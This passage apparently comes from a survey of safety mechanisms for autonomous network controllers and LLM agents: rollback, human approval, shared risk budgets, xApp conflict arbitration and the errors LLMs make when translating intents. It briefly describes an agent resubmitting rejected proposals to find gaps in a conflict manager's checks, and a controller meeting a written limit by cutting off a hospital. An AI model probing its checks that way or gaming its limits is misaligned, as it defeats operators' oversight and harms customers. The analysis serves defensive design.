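μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of alerts, V the number of SLA violations, L the number of unhealthy servers, and the w's are positive weights. A complete crash has infinite severity.

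The repair agent records the current state, runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, the repair stands. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a server raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so the repair stands. In another, a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

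Between repairs, then, severity never exceeds its level when the failure was first detected. The proof is short, because each repair ends either in a state that is no worse or in the state before it. It relies on three assumptions:

1. Only one agent can change the system at a time.
2. Undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly.
3. Each repair has a limited number of commands.

The guarantee does not cover what happens during a repair. In the second example, customers experience a severity of 30 until the undo agent finishes. Harm that triggers no alert does not count, and neither does a delayed fault that appears after the check. A weighted sum can also hide a bad trade-off. If all weights are equal, a repair that clears two alerts but causes one new SLA violation counts as an improvement. The proof also does not cover changes that no agent made, such as the normal rise and fall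 of load on a live network.

Exact undo is the hardest assumption to satisfy. STRATUS rejects actions it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when an action affects an application's own data or systems outside the cloud. In a mobile network, a controller can restore an antenna's tilt, but it cannot recover an emergency call that failed in the meantime or recharge a battery it drained.

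Liu and colleagues also describe outages that wipe out data or block access to the network. To guard against lost access, an operator can set equipment to return to its old configuration unless it receives a confirmation within, say, ten minutes.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark of emulated cloud failures. With the 2024 language model GPT-4o, it solved nine, and the best competing agent solved six. A version of STRATUS that could try only one repair solved two. A version that could try again without undoing the failed repair solved three. With so few problems, the lead over the competing agent is weak evidence that STRATUS is better, but the gap between nine and three suggests that undoing failed repairs matters a great deal. STRATUS was also slower, taking an average of 14 minutes per problem, while the competing agent took less than four.

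STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems on a second benchmark, ITBench, but in eight problems it relied on restarting failed components. This worked because the artificial faults did not return after a restart. A restart would not fix a wrong configuration or broken hardware. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) recommends safety properties that allow rollback of agents' actions and cites STRATUS in support, but the test results behind that recommendation come from emulated systems.

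### When the controller has to ask

Irreversible actions are obvious candidates for human approval. For other actions, Niemöller and colleagues propose letting the operator specify thresholds for predicted risk and model uncertainty in an intent.

Suppose the energy controller may act alone if it predicts at most a 0.1% chance of an outage, must ask an engineer if the chance is between 0.1% and 0.5%, and may never act if the chance is above 0.5%. A plan with a predicted chance of 0.05% would normally go ahead without approval. But if the 95% range for that estimate extends to 3%, the uncertainty exceeds its own threshold and the controller must send the plan to an engineer.

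The intent should also define what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. Waiting for permission to switch off a cell wastes only a little energy, but waiting during a power cut drains the backup batteries, so the controller needs a deadline and a default action.

If the operator relaxes these thresholds as trust grows, as Niemöller and colleagues suggest, it should first have enough relevant evidence. By the 3/n rule, 300 approved actions without an outage rule out only outage rates above about 1%. To let the controller act alone at up to 0.3% risk, the operator would want about 1,000 outage-free actions in the newly permitted range.

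Even that record would make the controller look better than it is, because engineers had already rejected its worst proposals. The operator should count those rejections too, and should tighten the threshold again after a major software upgrade, since the earlier record may no longer apply.

### Levels of authority for agents

Bilal and colleagues propose an "operational assurance contract" that ties a language-model agent's authority to the tools it may use, the evidence it must collect and the safeguards around it. The table summarizes their four levels.

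| Level | Permitted actions | Required evidence | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summarise and suggest queries | Sources for its observations | Rules on citing sources, limits on the number of requests |
| Analyst | Also run diagnostic tools | Possible causes and checks for contradictions | Rules for stopping and escalating, no unsupervised changes |
| Planner-executor | Also propose changes and carry them out with approved tools | The exact change, its preconditions, a risk estimate and evidence that rollback will work | Independent checks, human review, staged rollout and a rollback plan |
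| Closed-loop controller | Act continuously within a narrow range | Continuous monitoring and evidence of recovery | Strict limits on actions, automatic rollback and regular audits |

At the planner-executor level, the engineer reviews a structured bundle instead of a chat transcript. The bundle contains the proposed change, its preconditions, the required checks, the canary plan, the rollback triggers and links to the evidence. At the highest level, automatic rollback and later audits largely replace approval of individual actions, so the quality of the rollback matters most at that level.

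Bilal and colleagues present the contract as a template and do not claim to have validated it. None of the 13 operational systems they reviewed had been evaluated on the whole sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 22 systems based on language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate without changing anything, and two could make changes. Neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in live operation that measured both recovery and side effects. An operator could produce such evidence with a canary trial of the agent itself, in which it manages a few sites while engineers manage similar ones.

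### The weaknesses of approval

Human approval takes time that an operator may not have. Google's target allows each cloud zone only about four minutes of downtime a month, so Liu and colleagues expect any failure that needs human intervention to break it. Ericsson considers approval impractical where a system works faster than people can perceive and react. For such systems, it suggests algorithmic guards that don't use language models, because malicious text cannot corrupt these guards.

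An approved plan can also go out of date. In one of Google's failures, engineers planned a five-day operation on a large router and underestimated how much capacity it would remove. Failures in other cities then sent extra traffic through the same router, which began to lose data. Govindan and colleagues conclude that operators should reassess the risk at every step of an approved plan.

The number of approval requests is another problem. Hardware repairs occur in each of Google's data-centre networks every 35 minutes on average, or about 41 times a day. If an operator had 100 such networks and each repair needed a five-minute approval, approvals would take about 340 hours a day, the full-time work of 43 engineers. Alarms can overload engineers in the same way, so Govindan and colleagues want monitoring software to group them, estimate the risk of each problem and put the most serious first.

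Engineers who have time to review proposals may still approve them too readily. If one proposal in 200 is harmful, an engineer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.5% of the time, so her record looks excellent. The operator can test her attention by occasionally adding a proposal it knows is harmful, which the software will never carry out.

Automation also gives engineers less practice at diagnosing faults. Failures at Google lasted less than ten minutes only when the cause was obvious or the operators had experience diagnosing such problems. If a controller handles 98% of faults, engineers get a fiftieth of the practice they used to get, mostly on the hardest cases. Google periodically rehearses disasters. A mobile operator could also have engineers run one district by hand on some nights, though this would give up some energy savings.

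Human approval is most useful for rare actions that are hard to undo and can wait an hour, such as permanently removing a site. For frequent actions that the software can reverse quickly, small stages and automatic rollback probably protect users better than an engineer who approves hundreds of requests a week.

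## Several controllers under one risk limit

Small stages and automatic rollback limit the damage from one controller, but most operators run many controllers on the same network. Each can stay within its own risk limit while together they exceed the network's limit.

### Adding up the risks

Suppose ten controllers work in one district, and each has a 1% chance per night of causing an outage. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The chance is highest, at 10%, if no two controllers ever cause an outage on the same night. If a shared fault makes all ten fail on the same nights, the chance is only 1%.

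The 10% ceiling is an example of the union bound, which holds whether or not the failures are independent:

Pr(at least one outage) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here pᵢ is the chance that controller i causes an outage. An operator can therefore divide the allowed risk among its controllers. If the district's limit is a 0.5% chance per night of missing its speed target, each of the ten controllers could be allowed a 0.05% chance.

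Equal shares are safe but may waste most of the allowance. The energy controller's plan to switch off three cells had a 0.1% risk, so the controller could not carry it out with a share of 0.05%. If the other nine controllers need only 0.01% each, together they use 0.09%, which leaves 0.41% for the energy controller. Any division is safe as long as the shares add up to no more than 0.5%.

However, the bound holds only if each controller's risk estimate accounts for what the others do. Suppose a cell is at 55% load and its limit is 85%. The energy controller is about to switch off a neighbouring cell, which would add 20 points. A load balancer, which moves phones from busy cells to quieter ones, is about to add 15. Either action alone would leave the cell below its limit, but together they would take it to 90%. Each controller may report almost no risk, which is correct if the other does nothing.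 The sum of their estimates is then close to zero, although the overload is nearly certain.

### Two applications, one setting

Radio networks built to the O-RAN architecture are especially exposed to this problem because operators can combine control applications from different suppliers. Some of these applications, called xApps, act every 10 milliseconds to a second, while others, called rApps, act at intervals of more than a second. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the specifications, calls a conflict direct when two applications control the same setting, and indirect when they control different settings that affect each other or the same service. If nobody can observe that dependency, the conflict is implicit.

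*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) measured a direct conflict between two xApps over how much radio capacity a base station gives to mobile broadband. One xApp aimed for high throughput and, running alone, delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second. The other aimed to save energy and, running alone, used about 5 of the 50 available blocks of capacity. When both ran at once, neither reached its goal. Throughput was about half of what the first achieved alone, and the network used more capacity than the second did alone.

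The size of that loss is uncertain. The paper reports a 32% drop in another comparison of the same pair. The tests also used an emulated radio network with six phones, and both xApps were stand-ins that picked a random allocation around a fixed average every 250 milliseconds. Still, even two xApps with similar allocations reduced throughput by 16%.

A small difference between controllers' settings can make service unstable. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested two xApps using real radio transmissions, with one cell and up to three phones. One xApp favoured a priority slice, while the other split capacity equally between two slices. With one phone in each slice, both xApps gave the priority slice 50%. After a second phone joined that slice, the first xApp raised its share to 58%, while the other kept it at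 50%. In one run without arbitration, a phone's speed then fluctuated by a factor of more than two.

The effect also depends on how often each application acts. If both act every second, the setting may swing back and forth, but if one acts every 0.1 seconds and the other every five, the setting mostly stays where the faster one puts it. In *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026) use this to predict the joint effect from recordings of each application running alone. They weight each recording by how often the application acts, so one that acts every two seconds counts five times as much as one that acts every ten.

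On an emulated network, the predicted share of time below any given throughput was within 17 percentage points of the measured share. An operator could use these predictions to choose which applications to run together, but they are much too coarse to check a 0.5% limit. The method also assumes that neither application changes its behaviour because of the other. According to the paper, the predictions may become less accurate when the applications react strongly to each other.

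### Conflicts through a shared cell

The overloaded cell at 90% is an indirect conflict. *PACIFISTA* describes a similar case, in which one xApp moves phones to a cell that another then switches off to save energy. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) also models a load balancer, which changes the thresholds at which phones move between cells, and an energy saver, which switches off cells with little load. The two never request changes to the same setting, so software that only looks for contradictory requests would not detect the conflict.

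According to *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024), detecting an indirect conflict requires analysing the combined effect of the controllers' actions on the service after they have acted. By then customers may already have lost service. The cause may be hard to find, since each controller's log shows an action within its limit. The measurements above all come from direct conflicts, so they are weak evidence of how often indirect conflicts occur or how much harm they do.

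### The AWS outage of October 2025

Controllers can interfere with one another even when they run the same software and have the same goal. Such interference caused a long outage in the Northern Virginia region of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automation that maintained the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

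One component, the Planner, regularly produced a new plan listing the addresses that belonged to each of DynamoDB's names. Three copies of a second component, the Enactor, applied these plans independently from separate locations, so that updates could continue if one copy failed. The outage developed in four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied and began updating the names. It met unusually long delays.
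2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check from the first step was out of date.
4. The second Enactor's routine clean-up deleted the old plan because it was many versions behind. That plan was now in use, so all the addresses for the name disappeared.

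The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan. Engineers had to repair the system by hand and restored the addresses after a little over two and a half hours. Other automation prolonged the disruption. Software that managed AWS's servers had to register them again, but there were so many that registrations expired before it could finish. Later, health checks took working load-balancing equipment out of service because new servers had not yet received their network settings. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours in total.

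Redundancy normally reduces risk, because independent copies rarely fail together. But it also lets working copies harm one another.

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a switch to other equipment. This limit works even if nobody has foreseen the particular interaction.

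### Priorities and central arbiters

The simplest remedy is to rank the controllers or their intents. In their radio test, Sultana and colleagues used an arbiter that received every request before it reached the network. Whenever the two xApps requested different shares for the same slice, the arbiter rejected the lower-ranked xApp's request. The standard deviation of the phones' speeds averaged 0.65 megabits per second over ten runs with the arbiter and 2.96 over ten runs without it. Average speed was slightly higher with the arbiter, but it varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

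This arbiter needs only the setting each request would change and the ranking of the applications, so it cannot find indirect conflicts. A fixed ranking also ignores how much each application would gain or lose, so a trivial benefit to the higher-ranked application can override a large benefit to the other.

PACIFISTA applies priorities before deployment. It tests each application separately, then scores pairs from 0 to 1 on how differently the two applications affect the service. The operator sets a tolerance, and the software adds applications in order of priority as long as each new one's score with every application already chosen is within that tolerance. In one example, a tolerance of 0.25 lets an application run alongside only one of four others, while 0.5 lets it run alongside three.

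These scores are not probabilities of an outage, so an operator cannot convert a tolerance of 0.25 into a share of a 0.5% limit. Comparing applications in pairs can also miss a problem. If three applications each add 10 points of load to a cell at 60%, any two of them take it to 80%, but all three take it to 90%.

An arbiter that predicts the result of conflicting requests can let harmless ones through. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, tested such an arbiter on two xApps, one that raises transmission power to improve coverage and one that lowers it to save energy. The arbiter predicts the weakest signal in the cell and uses the conformal method to add a margin based on past prediction errors. In the paper's example, the signal must stay at −95 dBm or stronger, the margin is 3.36 decibels, and the two xApps request changes of +1 and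 −1 decibel.

| Weakest signal now | Arbiter's decision | Power changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| −90 dBm | Tolerate the conflict | Both |
| −95 dBm | Wait for the next measurement | Only the increase |
| −102 dBm | Intervene | Only the increase |

If the result is still uncertain after a set number of cycles, the arbiter allows only the part of the power cut that fits within the margin. At −92.5 dBm, that is 14% of the requested cut. In a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 phones, the method avoided 30% of unnecessary interventions.

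The operator sets an error tolerance for each service measure, and Wadud and colleagues add these tolerances using the union bound. With 5% for signal strength and 5% for throughput, the chance of wrongly tolerating a conflict is at most 10%, provided that future prediction errors resemble past ones. But the tolerance applies to each decision, and the xApps in the simulation act every half-second. With a 5% tolerance, an arbiter that tolerated a conflict in every cycle could be wrong up to 360 times an hour on average. The arbiter also needs a tested model of how each setting affects each protected measure, which is harder to obtain for indirect conflicts.

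Many arbiters respond only after a conflict has harmed the service. In a simulation in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026), an energy-saving xApp lowered transmission power, and throughput dropped below its SLA threshold. The detector waited ten seconds before reporting the conflict, and the arbiter then restored throughput by choosing a compromise power level.

A project that TM Forum presented in Copenhagen in June 2026 checks actions before they reach the network. Its conflict manager compares each proposal with all active intents and can approve, reject or defer it, or request a changed version. This check requires much more information. Every intent must declare its target, constraints, priority, period of validity and acceptable trade-offs, and every controller must declare which settings it can change and its blast radius.

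When the conflict manager rejects a proposal, it returns the reason, and an AI agent can revise the proposal and resubmit it without human help. This is useful, but it also lets the agent search for errors in the conflict manager's checks. If the conflict manager wrongly approves 1% of harmful proposals and an agent submits 20 harmful variants, the chance that at least one passes is 18%, assuming independent errors. The operator could limit attempts or send repeatedly rejected proposals to an engineer. The project team expects the framework to help operators cut running costs by more than 30%, but its account includes no measurements to support this.

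### A shared risk budget

An arbiter could keep one risk budget for the district and deduct the risk each action adds, instead of giving each controller a permanent share. Suppose the limit is 0.5% a night and the arbiter has approved an energy plan with a 0.2% risk. The load balancer then proposes an action that would carry a 0.05% risk if every cell were on. But the energy plan puts some cells to sleep, and with those cells off, the two actions together carry a 0.6% risk. The arbiter should therefore count the load balancer's action as adding 0.4% and reject it, because only 0.3% is left.

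Counting the increase in risk that each action causes against the limit accounts for the other controllers, but the arbiter needs a model of the whole district, such as a digital twin, to calculate that increase. The result also depends on the order of requests, because an early request can use up the risk allowance that a more valuable action needs later. The operator could reserve part of the allowance for important controllers or have the arbiter collect requests for a few minutes and choose the best combination.

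The arbiter should also use its own risk estimates or hold every supplier to the same standard of evidence, because otherwise a controller that underestimates its risks would get more of its actions approved. Sultana's team tested an arbiter that applies a fixed priority, and Wadud's team tested one that applies a separate tolerance for each service measure. Neither arbiter keeps a shared budget, so these results do not show how well one would work.

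### Rechecking accepted decisions

A separate software layer would do the rechecking that Belter and Głąbowski proposed in September 2026. For each decision, the layer would rely on a record of the action, the assumptions that make it safe, and the resources and other controllers it depends on.

In their example, an energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, one of a cell's frequency channels. It assumes demand will stay low and no other controller needs the carrier. Another controller then predicts a rise in traffic, which invalidates the first decision. The layer changes the action from switching the carrier off to reducing its power. It could instead delay or reject the action, or switch the carrier back on if it was already off.

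The layer can take assumptions from the operator's rules, the state of the network when the controller decided, tools that estimate which inputs mattered, and records of past behaviour, so it does not need access to a neural network's internal workings. If this information is incomplete, the layer treats a decision as valid only while conditions remain as they were. Traffic changes constantly, so the operator still has to define how much change should trigger a recheck.

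Fast control loops also leave little time for checks. If a controller must act within 100 milliseconds, takes 60 to decide and needs 25 to carry out the action, the layer has 15 left for its check. Checking every pair of controllers takes 45 comparisons for ten controllers and 4,950 for a hundred. A map of dependencies would let the layer check only the controllers that share a resource. If time runs out, Belter and Głąbowski would reject the lower-priority action. This default can be wrong, for example if the rejected action would have woken a cell that customers needed. They also do not say what to do when two controllers are equally important, and they have not yet tested the design.

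Such a record could have helped in the AWS outage. If the delayed Enactor's plan had carried the assumption that no newer plan had been applied, rechecking that assumption just before the update could have stopped the update. But the recheck and the update would have to be one indivisible step, or another Enactor could apply a newer plan between them.

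## When the stated limit is not what the operator meant

Shields, staged rollouts and arbiters enforce a limit as the operator wrote it. If the written limit leaves something out or measures the wrong thing, a controller can comply with it every night and still harm customers, without setting off an alarm because it has broken no limit.

### Requirements that nobody stated

The night-time energy controller may switch off a booster cell only where other cells cover the area completely. Suppose 40 lifts in the district have emergency phones with old radios that work only on the booster cell's frequency band. When the controller switches off the cell, the map still shows full coverage, but the lift phones lose their connection. If the district has 20,000 devices, these phones are 0.2% of them, far below the 5% that the speed target allows to be slow. An engineer who knew about the lifts would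 have left the cell on without being told. The controller works only from the stated intent, so Niemöller and colleagues want operators to write down even common-sense goals.

An omission does more damage when the controller optimises, because service then tends to get worse in exactly the respects that the intent leaves out. If the intent limits only speed, for example, the controller will allow longer delays to save even one more kilowatt-hour.

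Bimo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN*, encountered unstated requirements in a simulated campus network. One request was to "decrease downlink throughput by 20% in 5 minutes" for a slice. The system held the slice at 18 megabits per second, down from about 22, until the policy ended. The capacity settings then stayed at their last values, and throughput began to swing sharply. The request did not include restoring the old settings, although most people would probably take that for granted. In a second test, a request about another slice arrived two minutes into a ten-minute request, and the control application replaced the first policy with the second. Neither request specified that both should apply.

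### Measures that hide the harm

Suppose a district has 200 sites with equal traffic, and the operator limits average delay to 20 milliseconds. One site is a hospital, and the other 199 have a delay of 12 milliseconds.

| Service at the hospital | Average delay of delivered messages | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 14 ms | 12.01 ms | Yes |
| Barely usable, 1,000 ms | 16.94 ms | Yes |
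| None | 12.00 ms | Yes |

The average is lowest when the hospital has no service, because messages that never arrive have no delay to count. A controller that minimised this average could lower it slightly by cutting the hospital off.

Limiting the share of badly served users has a similar weakness. If at most 5% of 20,000 phones may be slow, the limit permits 1,000 slow phones, and all 600 phones in the hospital could be among them.

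The operator could instead require that at least 99% of messages at each hospital arrive within 20 milliseconds, with lost messages counted as late. TeaVaR uses a similar idea when it scores a routing plan by its worst-served pair of sites. But one broken router at one site can then breach the limit and stop energy saving across the district. The operator also has to decide which sites to protect this way, and the network has to measure each one separately.

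### Limits that go out of date

Clemm and colleagues call it "intent drift" when a network gradually stops meeting its intent. A network can also keep meeting its intent after that intent no longer fits what customers need.

If a software upgrade makes delays appear at 70% load instead of 85%, the energy controller's 85% load limit for neighbouring cells is too loose, but the morning report still shows full compliance. Changes outside the network can have the same effect. If an ambulance service moves its radios onto the public mobile network, a limit written for people watching video now also applies to emergency calls.

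In the life cycle that Clemm and colleagues describe, people adjust an intent after reading reports on how well the network meets it. This works poorly when a limit is outdated, because a report on compliance with the old limit gives nobody a reason to change it.

An operator could store the reason for a limit next to its value, for example "85%, because delays appear above this load in the current software release". A new release would trigger a review, much as Belter and Głąbowski want software to recheck a controller's decision when its assumptions change. A review date would also catch changes that nobody linked to the limit. The old limit should stay in force until somebody has reviewed it, because an expired limit gives no protection.

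### From the operator's words to a formal intent

Few operators will want to write RDF by hand, so many research systems use a language model to translate ordinary sentences into a formal intent or a command. The translation can be well formed but wrong. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 139 groups of papers on network decisions, distinguishes between a valid format, a correct decision, and evidence that the network then delivered the result.

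*Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026) gives an example of two valid switch commands that differ by one character. One allows up to ten device addresses on a port and the other allows one, yet the pair scores 0.93 out of 1 on a common measure of text similarity. Writing 5% instead of 0.5% in a risk limit is the same kind of mistake, and ontology validation accepts both values.

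Language models can write formal specifications that have correct syntax but the wrong meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when language models write problems in PDDL, a formal planning language, the syntax is correct more than 96% of the time, but on one benchmark the meaning was correct only 25% to 34% of the time.

Results for networks vary widely. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested models on requests to change who may access what, and accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 96.9% depending on the model. Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026), in *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, tested ten small open models on requests to place a service on a suitable server. Martins, Mokrushin and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Driven 6G Service Orchestration*, used six commercial models to translate service orders into TM Forum's vocabulary.

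| Study | Test requests | Correct results | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 716 placement requests, 195 of them invalid | At best 87.9% of valid requests fully correct | Wrong values, invented or dropped requirements |
| Alsamarneh and Alhussein | 198 requests for switch commands, many deliberately vague | About 20%, or 66–67% when given a command template | Wrong commands, including errors the model repeats consistently |
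| Bimo and colleagues | 500 requests to change a radio slice | 96.8%, or 99.8% with a second model as checker | Wrong format, or valid but wrong policies |
| Martins and colleagues | 360 runs in ordinary language | 90% on clear requests, 87% on requests with unfamiliar terms | Invented or dropped requirements |

The percentages are not comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and in what counts as correct. They are also only indirect evidence about risk limits, because the requests in the tests concern service quality, access and switch settings.

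In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, the best models translated stated thresholds well but struggled when they had to look up a value. One request was for the server with the lowest memory use, which was 34.27%. A model picked the right server but wrote 18.0%, that server's storage use. With a different prompt and request, the same model added an unrequested requirement to run the service near the users. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, the best models invented something in about one response in 100.

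Dropped requirements are more worrying for a risk limit, and they appear in several studies. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, 43% of the answers to invalid requests, across all models and prompts, contained requirements anyway. Most often the model kept the location, which it could interpret, and silently discarded the rest. *Bridging Language Models and Formal Methods for Intent-Driven Optical Network Design* (2025) reports that a model given a vague phrase such as "reasonable latency" sometimes left out the whole constraint. The paper treats this as a strength because the model does not invent a precise number. For a risk limit, leaving out the constraint is worse than inventing a number, because an intent without the limit is easier to fulfil and no later step would fail.

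GPT-5 behaved similarly in Martins and colleagues' tests. When a request combined "ultra-low latency" with a frame rate, which the service catalogue did not cover, the model sometimes dropped both. It recovered only 75% of the constraints in such requests, yet the benchmark counted 95% of its runs as successes because they led to the right type of service. The success rate did not show the missing constraints, just as the average delay did not show the hospital's delay. *A Reproducible Semantic Benchmark for Multivendor DSM-to-CLI Translation* (2026) also found that overall accuracy concealed one model's repeated failure on Huawei equipment.

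The wording of a request also affects whether a model rejects it. The best model and prompt in Ahmed and colleagues' test rejected 191 of the 195 invalid requests. The team then rewrote the requests as people might type them, with background remarks, reordered conditions or typing errors. The rejection rate for invalid requests fell in 15 of the 16 retested combinations of model and prompt, by up to 18.8 percentage points. Reordering made contradictions harder to spot, and polite opening sentences made invalid requests look normal.

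### Ranking translations by uncertainty

An operator cannot check a translation against the correct answer, because it does not have one. Alsamarneh and Alhussein instead had their model, an open one that they had trained further on commands for one type of Juniper switch, translate each request several times and measured how much the results differed. If n of the K translations are identical, that version has a share p = n/K, and the uncertainty is

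U = −Σ p log p / log K

The sum covers every distinct version. U is 0 if all the translations agree and 1 if all differ. If four of five translations agree, U is about 0.31.

The score was useful for deciding which translations to review first. Without extra context, about 80% of translations were wrong. Withholding the most uncertain ones lowered the error rate among the rest to about 59%, averaged over all possible amounts withheld. With a command template, the error rate fell from about 33% to 18% by the same measure. Five translations per request worked almost as well as 30, so the method needs relatively little computation.

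The score was much worse as a probability. When the model made 30 translations, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 56 to 59 percentage points, except with the template. An operator therefore cannot use U to enforce a rule such as "accept translations with at most a 1% chance of error". Agreement also does not reveal errors that the model makes every time, so U is 0 if the model always turns "half a per cent" into 5%.

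Alsamarneh and Alhussein also measured the model's uncertainty about each word of a command. The model tended to be more uncertain about values, such as port numbers, when requests left them out. It also tended to be more uncertain about the command's fixed keywords when the task was described unclearly, but this link was weaker. Software could use the difference to ask a more specific question, such as "which port?" instead of "please rephrase".

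### Reading the intent back

Asking the operator what they meant can help considerably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a test of translation into temporal logic, the notation behind Ericsson's antenna shield. Accuracy was 86% when the user could resolve ambiguities and 44% otherwise. Clemm and colleagues likewise expect people to refine an intent in a dialogue before the network acts on it.

The software should generate the read-back from the formal intent. If the language model just rephrases the operator's sentence, it may repeat "half a per cent" correctly while the intent contains 5%. Consequences are also easier to judge than formal terms. Many operators would overlook a misplaced decimal point in a nightly limit but notice that 5% allows about 18 slow nights a year, while 0.5% allows about two.

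*LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) presents Clarify, a prototype that uses examples to check what the operator meant. Clarify adds rules to ordered lists in which the first matching rule decides what happens to traffic or a route. A new rule that is correct by itself can have the wrong effect because of its position. Clarify finds a case where two positions would give different results and shows both to the operator, who chooses the right one. Each choice can rule out half the remaining positions, so seven choices would be enough to place a rule that overlaps with 100 others.

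The evidence for Clarify is thin. The prototype chooses only between the top and the bottom of a list. In a small artificial network with three configured routers, it asked 17 questions while building 14 lists. Mondal and colleagues call it "only a toy demonstration" and have not tested whether busy operators answer such questions correctly.

A second model can do some of the checking. Bimo and colleagues added one that compares each translation with the whole conversation and sends errors back for correction. Errors fell from 16 in 500 to 1 in 500, even though a much smaller model now did the first translation. However, some of the original errors were only formatting errors, and the checker can misinterpret the operator in the same way as the translator.

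### Simulating what the limit allows

A simulation can reveal limits that the operator left out of the intent, which a read-back would not show. The operator could replay last year's nights in a digital twin and search for the plan that does the most harm while meeting every limit. In the hospital example, the search would soon show that the limits allow cutting off the hospital. The operator could then add a limit for hospitals and search again.

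*NetInspector* (2026) takes a related approach to policies that a language model has translated. It treats each policy as untrusted and checks it against live data on the network's layout, groups and resources before deployment. An agent approves the policy only after confirming that it breaks no security rule, such as one that keeps certain groups apart. This catches conflicts with known rules, but neither method would find the lift phones unless somebody had recorded which frequency bands they need. Hossain and Aljoby leave open which properties anyone can guarantee before deployment and which need evidence from the running network.

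### Reporting impossible requirements

Software can also alert the operator when no plan satisfies an intent. Martins and colleagues' system compares each requirement with the range that each service in the catalogue can deliver. It rejected every infeasible request, such as a video conference for 5,000 participants. The 90 runs in ordinary language covered only three different requests, each repeated five times on each of six models, but the result is plausible because the system decides by a fixed comparison of numbers.

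Language models are less reliable when they have to notice the problem themselves. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a decision engine escalated only 4 of 120 infeasible routes. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, no model without worked examples or reasoning rejected any of the requests that required a service to run both near the users and in a central cloud. Bilal and colleagues recommend letting the language model resolve ambiguities and propose candidates, while separate tools decide what is correct.

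A feasibility check can detect a limit that is stricter than the operator meant, but not one that is looser, because loosening a limit never makes it harder to meet.

### Conservative defaults and near misses

If an intent contains no risk limit, because the operator forgot it or a model dropped it, the software can apply a strict default instead of allowing unlimited risk. Another default could restore the old settings when a policy ends. Clemm and colleagues suggest a deeper level of security intents that override ordinary ones and that people can change only through specially protected procedures. The same arrangement would suit basic risk limits. Malicious or forged intents are another reason to let only authorised people change limits and to check every intent before it takes effect.

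An operator could also set a default limit for everything it forgot to mention, such as a rule that no measured indicator may fall far below its usual level. Such a default has to be loose or cover only some indicators. If the network tracks 200 indicators and each has an independent 1% chance per night of crossing its threshold through normal variation, at least one will cross on 87% of nights.

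Near misses can reveal what the defaults do not cover. Suppose the hospital loses its mobile signal for an hour, but nobody is harmed because staff happen to be using a fixed line. Software that records only breaches of limits would miss the outage if no limit covered it. The operator would also need to review complaints and unusual measurements, and check each time whether the controller broke a limit or stayed within a bad one. A bad limit has to be rewritten, because a more accurate shield would only enforce it more faithfully. There seems to be no published measurement of how much such reviews improve the limits of autonomous networks, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

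### The burden of writing everything down

Operators adopted intents partly to avoid specifying everything. According to Clemm and colleagues, an operator who writes an intent does not have to list events, conditions and actions. But the risk intent for the energy controller already had 16 entries for a single district. With ten controllers in each of 50 districts, operators would have to write and maintain 500 such intents, with 8,000 entries in total.

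Long lists of rules in existing networks can be hard to understand because the rules overlap and conflict. Mondal and colleagues examined 11,088 access-control lists in a campus network and found that 37.7% contained rules that conflicted for some traffic. The share was about 18.6% excluding cases where one rule was an exception to a broader one. In a large cloud network, 48 of 237 lists had more than 20 overlaps. Risk limits with many exceptions could become just as hard to understand.

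No list of limits will ever be complete. But a controller without written limits still makes the same trade-offs, inside its program or the weights of a neural network, where an operator cannot easily find an omission. A hospital's representative can read a written intent and point out that it doesn't mention hospitals. A correction to the intent still applies after the operator replaces the controller, although an outdated limit does too.

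An operator also needs fewer limits than rules. A rule describes what to do in one situation, so the number of rules grows with the situations and controllers. The limit "no hospital may lose service" applies to the energy controller, the load balancer and any controller the operator buys later. Writing limits is most worthwhile for a short list of serious harms, with defaults for the rest.

Sharing entries reduces the work further. If 15 of each intent's 16 entries come from a network-wide standard, the 500 intents need only 515 entries. However, a mistake in the standard then affects all 500 intents at once, so an operator should introduce changes to it in stages, as with any other network change.
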